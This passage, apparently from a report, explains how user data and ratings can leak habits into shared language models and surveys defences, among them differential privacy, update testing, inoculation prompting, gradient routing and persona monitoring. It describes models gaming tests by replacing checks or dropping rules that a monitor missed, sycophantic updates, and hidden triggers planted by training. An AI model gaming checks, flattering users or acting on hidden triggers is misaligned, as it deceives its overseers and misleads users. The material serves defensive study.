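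A filter for personal details removes only what it recognizes. If it caught 99% of a million sensitive details, it would leave 10,000 in the data, probably the oddly worded ones. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies to support their view that simple anonymization is not enough. The filter also wouldn't remove the merchant's ratings, since the name of a timber firm isn't private.

### Federated learning

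In *federated learning*, the data never leaves the user's device. Ruth's phone downloads the shared model, trains it briefly on her messages and sends back only the resulting change to the weights. The server averages the changes from many phones and repeats the process. These changes end up in the model everyone gets, unlike the on-device adapters that stay with one user.

A phone's change to the weights can itself reveal training data, so a provider can add *secure aggregation*, which reveals only the sum of the phones' changes to the server. Suppose Ruth's phone has to report 3 and her apprentice's has to report 5. The two phones share a random number, say 40. Ruth's phone adds it and sends 43, while the apprentice's subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct total, but neither message reveals the original number. Real systems do this for every weight and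 with many more phones.

Secure aggregation keeps Ruth's update from the provider, but it does not limit what the finished model reveals to a stranger. If her phone's update contains information about her epilepsy, so does the total, whether or not the server saw who sent it. Secure aggregation also makes the merchant harder to stop. A server that sees only totals can't clip his update or notice that it is a thousand times too large, so the phones have to do the clipping, and he may have tampered with his phone. The provider then needs another cryptographic check on the size of each update.

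Federated learning therefore also needs user-level differential privacy, and much of the practical work on user-level privacy began there. Ganesh and Charles explain that training in a data centre is more flexible because the developer can choose which users to include at each step, whereas in federated learning a user's phone may be switched off or out of range.

### What providers document

The clearest documented use in a product is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Charles and colleagues cite it as an industrial system that gives formal user-level guarantees, using federated learning and a related method of adding noise. Gboard's language models suggest the next word and are far smaller than those behind chat assistants.

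For larger shared models, Google documents differential privacy in VaultGemma, but the protected unit is a sequence of text. According to the VaultGemma paper, two copies of the same sequence count as separate units, and some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. By the general rule, text that appeared seven times would have a privacy budget of 14. VaultGemma is also a research release trained mainly on web pages, code and scientific articles, not on Gemini users' chats.

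For consumer chats, the documented measures are mostly filtering data and removing account links. No provider of a major assistant seems to have published a per-user value of ε or a cap on each user's ratings.

The extra computation and lower accuracy of differentially private training are more likely obstacles than a lack of software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes free tools for clipping, adding noise, tracking the privacy budget and checking the result with canaries, and Google used the same library to train VaultGemma. When Kandpal and colleagues trained their small model privately, each run took 24 hours instead of an hour and a half. Even at the very loose privacy budget of ε = 32, the model was worse than one trained without privacy for a third of one pass through the data.

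## Testing a shared update for leaked behaviour

Even strict user-level privacy does not stop the model from learning habits that many users reward. The developer has to compare the model's behaviour before and after the update to find them.

### Four measurements

Suppose a developer has trained a model on ratings from Ruth and other joiners, and wants to know whether it now recommends Ruth's timber merchant to other users. The developer asks the old and new models the same questions about timber, once with Ruth's memory note in the prompt and once without it. The rates below are invented.

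| Answers naming the merchant | Old model | New model | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 4% | 12% | +8 | +1.19 |
| Without the note | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.1 | +0.69 |

Strangers now see the merchant's name twice as often, and in log-odds the change without the note is 58% as large as the change with it. In percentage points, the change seems limited to cases where the note is present, so a developer who looked only at that measure would probably approve this update.

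The old model needs testing with the note too, because a note can change answers without any training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on claims that deserved correction or at least a caveat. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question made the models wrongly agree 6.97 points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about science and coding slightly reduced agreement. The users were synthetic, but the controls are worth copying. Swapping in another user's note would show whether the model is reacting to the content of Ruth's note or to the presence of any note.

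An update also changes many things at once, so to attribute the rise to the joiners' ratings, the developer would need to train another new model in the same way but without those ratings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this kind of comparison between models trained on harmful advice and a copy trained only on correct advice.

### How many answers it takes

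Kaplan puts the smallest change a test can reliably detect at 2.8 standard errors. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each model is therefore about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, this is 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 answers from each model. The developer would expect the merchant's name in about 23 of the old model's answers and 47 of the new model's. For a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the developer needs about 31,500 answers from each model.

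A rise this small still matters in a large product. If 500 million people each ask one question a week, an extra 0.1% of answers is half a million a week.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so the developer can't just ask 30 questions 800 times each. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each trait, worded each question six ways, and counted the six wordings as one unit. On questions about whether a model seeks resources it doesn't need, this design could detect changes of roughly 3 to 11 points, which is far too coarse for the merchant.

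Searching for a firm's name is also easier than recognizing flattery, which usually requires a second model as judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers, the measured rates become about 1.1% and 1.2%, and the developer needs around 182,000 answers from each model.

### What the test misses

Someone would run this test on the merchant only if they already suspected him. OpenAI checked for "goblin" only because a researcher had noticed the word in a few outputs, and the coding tests Cursor runs before each release wouldn't detect mentions of a timber firm. An overall score can miss the leak too. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

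A developer can count many habits in the same set of answers. Testing 1,000 words and names at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms, but a threshold strict enough to prevent most of them raises the required sample to only about 72,000 answers per model. This seems well worth doing for words and names, though it won't find a subtler habit that nobody has thought to describe.

The test can also miss a habit that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no malicious answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code. Malicious answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions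 but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. An updated model could pass a general test and still promote Ruth's merchant whenever somebody mentions a workshop, so some test prompts should resemble the training conversations.

Testing a model only with reasoning switched on, or only with it off, can miss a change in its behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved almost exactly like the copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 points less often on the questions about seeking resources. These were small open models with deliberately induced faults, but testing both settings takes little extra work.

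### OpenAI's revised release review

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could also block a launch. It committed to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch.

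The changes address what went wrong in April, when OpenAI released the update despite expert testers' unease. But they leave a lot to judgement, since OpenAI didn't publish a sycophancy rate above which it would stop a launch.

There is some evidence that testing has improved since then, nearly all of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model in sensitive conversations. After OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the share of responses that fell short of its standards dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also created new test sets for the October version, including one on emotional reliance. This is a proper before-and-after comparison, but of a repair made after GPT-5 was already in use.

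The goblins are evidence on the other side, since they reached users months after OpenAI revised its review. They were mostly harmless, so OpenAI might reasonably have released the models anyway, but the review didn't find the cause in time to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also seems to have published no case of blocking a launch over personality or sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how often the new rule has made a difference.

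Outsiders can repeat tests on the finished product. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model name was the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Developers can also try to stop a habit from spreading during training, before testing for it. With *inoculation prompting*, the method used in the Spanish and French experiment, they include an instruction to show the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then omit that instruction when they deploy the model.

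The method can separate two habits that appear in the same answers. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. A developer might hope to train a model on Ruth's corrections in the same way without it learning her bluntness.

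Another experiment supports the idea that inoculation works by making the trait unsurprising during training. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model to associate one invented name with capitals and another with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The prompt therefore has to make the model show the trait, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to do this for traits such as giving bad medical advice, possibly because the original model refused.

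The main danger is that the instruction becomes a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous details that match Hitler's life, adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. When tested without that line, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the researchers restored the line, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, often made the models call themselves Hitler.

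In a similar test with insecure code, even harmless system prompts about being truthful or direct brought out malicious answers. This is a problem for personalization because many users ask for directness. If a developer used a line about blunt joiners to inoculate against everything in Ruth's ratings, another user's request for direct answers might bring back her merchant as well.

Training on the model's own answers, as happens with ratings, may reduce this risk. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from examples it had written itself, restoring the inoculation prompt produced malicious answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Related harmless prompts produced no malicious answers. The benefit was much less clear for Qwen3-32B.

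Labelling mistakes matter too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests the method on only the examples that show the unwanted trait. Missing some of these examples increased leakage at every error rate tested, while mistakenly adding the prompt to clean examples made comparatively little difference. A developer who is unsure whether an answer reflects Ruth's tastes should therefore probably label it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most likely to bring a trait back produce internal activity similar to the training prompt's, which may help with testing afterwards.

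### Confining the update

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control which parameters learn from which data. During training, the system multiplies each example's gradient by a mask, which can block changes to some of the parameters.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply this with two adapters on a frozen model. The developer keeps one adapter and deletes the other after training. If m is 1 for an example that a monitor has flagged and 0 otherwise, the contributions to the two updates are

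kept adapter: (1 − m) × gradient

disposable adapter: (1 + m) × gradient

Flagged examples update only the disposable adapter, at double strength, while unflagged examples update both. Training also includes steps with only the kept adapter active, so that the model still works after the disposable one is removed.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, which the monitor caught, or by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on and almost never after the researchers deleted the disposable one.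 It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

The routing was responsible for the drop in cheating. When both adapters learned from every example, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%. Inoculation prompting also reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Ward and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which cheated, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating records. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the routed model's advantage was much less clear. Each method had only one training run.

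The approach seems well suited to personalization, though nobody seems to have tested it there. The provider knows when a memory or personal adapter was active, so it could flag those conversations without a monitor. Useful skills may also end up in the disposable adapter and be lost with it. In two of six small test environments, performance fell almost to zero when the model did not practise with the kept adapter alone.

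Unflagged examples are another weakness, since they change the adapter that the developer keeps. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that once a model has begun storing a kind of knowledge in designated parameters, unlabelled examples of it mostly update those parameters, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in their own experiments. If Ruth's apprentice likes the same merchant and his chats go unflagged, training on them could still add a preference for that merchant to the kept adapter.

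### Watching and steering persona directions

A developer can also look for changes inside the model. A *persona vector* is the direction that separates a model's internal activity when it shows a trait from its activity when it doesn't:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

If activity moves along v during training, the trait is probably becoming stronger. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks several such traits at successive checkpoints. According to Kaplan, this monitor distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three kinds of data that were not used to build it. It flagged harmful training at about the same point as tests of the model's answers did, so it may be more useful for saving computation than for giving an earlier warning.

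However, internal readings can reveal problems that don't appear in a model's answers. In Kaplan's medical experiment, these readings changed steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even though the reasoning model's answers looked normal. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to cheat on coding tasks activated the villain feature more strongly, although it scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

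The team also found the villain feature and three sarcasm features among the 100 features that changed most on the training data, without using any test questions. This method could help find habits nobody has listed, but someone still has to interpret each feature, and the team already knew what kind of fault it was looking for. A narrow habit, such as preferring one timber merchant, might not have its own feature.

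*Preventative steering* uses the same vector to prevent a change. During training, the system adds a multiple of v to the model's activity, which temporarily strengthens the unwanted trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, much as with an inoculation prompt. The developer removes the vector before release. When Ward and colleagues tried this on the number puzzles, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model did worse at the puzzles than with routing. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the work recommending the method did not test refusals, even though other kinds of steering can weaken refusals while successfully changing the intended trait.

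### Predicting how far a trait will spread

It would help to know in advance how far a habit learned on one subject will spread to others. In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reported a fairly simple rule for two traits, giving unsafe advice and agreeing too much. They fine-tuned five models with between seven and 14 billion parameters and found that

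Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is how often the trait appears on the subject used in training, and p_other is how often it appears on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β determines how fast the trait spreads as the model learns it.

For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell roughly on the same line. When the researchers predicted a model's rates from a line fitted to the other models, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 would be perfect. Some predictions were much worse. A developer also has to measure both rates in several models before fitting a line.

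Common precautions hardly changed the line. Using a smaller adapter or penalizing large weights reduced the spread mainly by teaching the model less of the intended behaviour. But training only the last three layers helped with unsafe advice. Among models trained on medical questions, the slope for DIY advice was 0.37 after training only the last three layers and 0.63 after training only the first three. If we assume α is −1 in both cases for illustration, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice about 40% of the time with the lower slope and 60% with the higher.

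The result for sycophancy is less encouraging. It appeared on other subjects at almost the same rate as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. If that holds for larger models, a developer who rewards agreement in relationship advice should expect similar agreement about medicine and money. But the study measured spread between subjects, not between users, so we can't use it to predict how much of Ruth's bluntness would reach a stranger.

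### Restoring safety after an update

Some damage from user data is predictable enough that a developer can prepare a repair. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe model and a copy whose safety training has been deliberately weakened. The researchers train an adapter that makes the weakened copy behave like the safe one, then keep only the adapter layers that respond most to harmful requests. After each update, they attach this adapter and adjust only one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength in that layer.

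Across five models and four tasks, harmful requests succeeded 32.2% of the time on average before fine-tuning, 39.9% afterwards and 28.4% with the adapter. Task accuracy stayed at about 90%. This is useful for a provider that updates often, but more than a quarter of the harmful requests still worked. The tasks, such as sorting news and judging film reviews, did not involve learning from users' chats. The adapter works only on models with the same architecture and would not stop a model from favouring a merchant.

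A developer could instead find the risky examples before training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures which way a model's weights move when it learns from harmful answers and from safe ones. It then scores each example by how much more its update points in the harmful direction than in the safe one. This can identify examples that an ordinary content filter would miss.

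The same study also shows why refusal tests may give a late warning. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions, its weights first moved quickly in the harmful direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. A provider that makes frequent small updates should measure the total movement since the last full safety check, because each update may look harmless by itself.

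### Staged release and rollback

A provider can release an update to a small share of users first and compare the answers they get with those other users get. Suppose 1% of 500 million users get the new model, and one question in a thousand is about timber. One question per person would produce 5,000 timber answers, so the provider would need about five questions per person to reach the 23,500 in the earlier calculation. A change that affects every subject would show up much faster, as long as someone is measuring it.

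If the provider finds a fault, it can restore the old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This removes the habit from the deployed model, but the faulty model's answers may still be in the company's data. OpenAI fine-tunes on ideal responses written by people "or existing models", and the goblin habit spread to later models through reused answers. People who rated the flattering version of GPT-4o may also have approved answers that a later model should not copy.

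To complete a rollback, the provider would have to record which model version wrote each answer and exclude the faulty version's answers and ratings from future training. Searching the data for the habit itself is less reliable. A filter can easily remove "goblin", but it would have found no German in the number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German.
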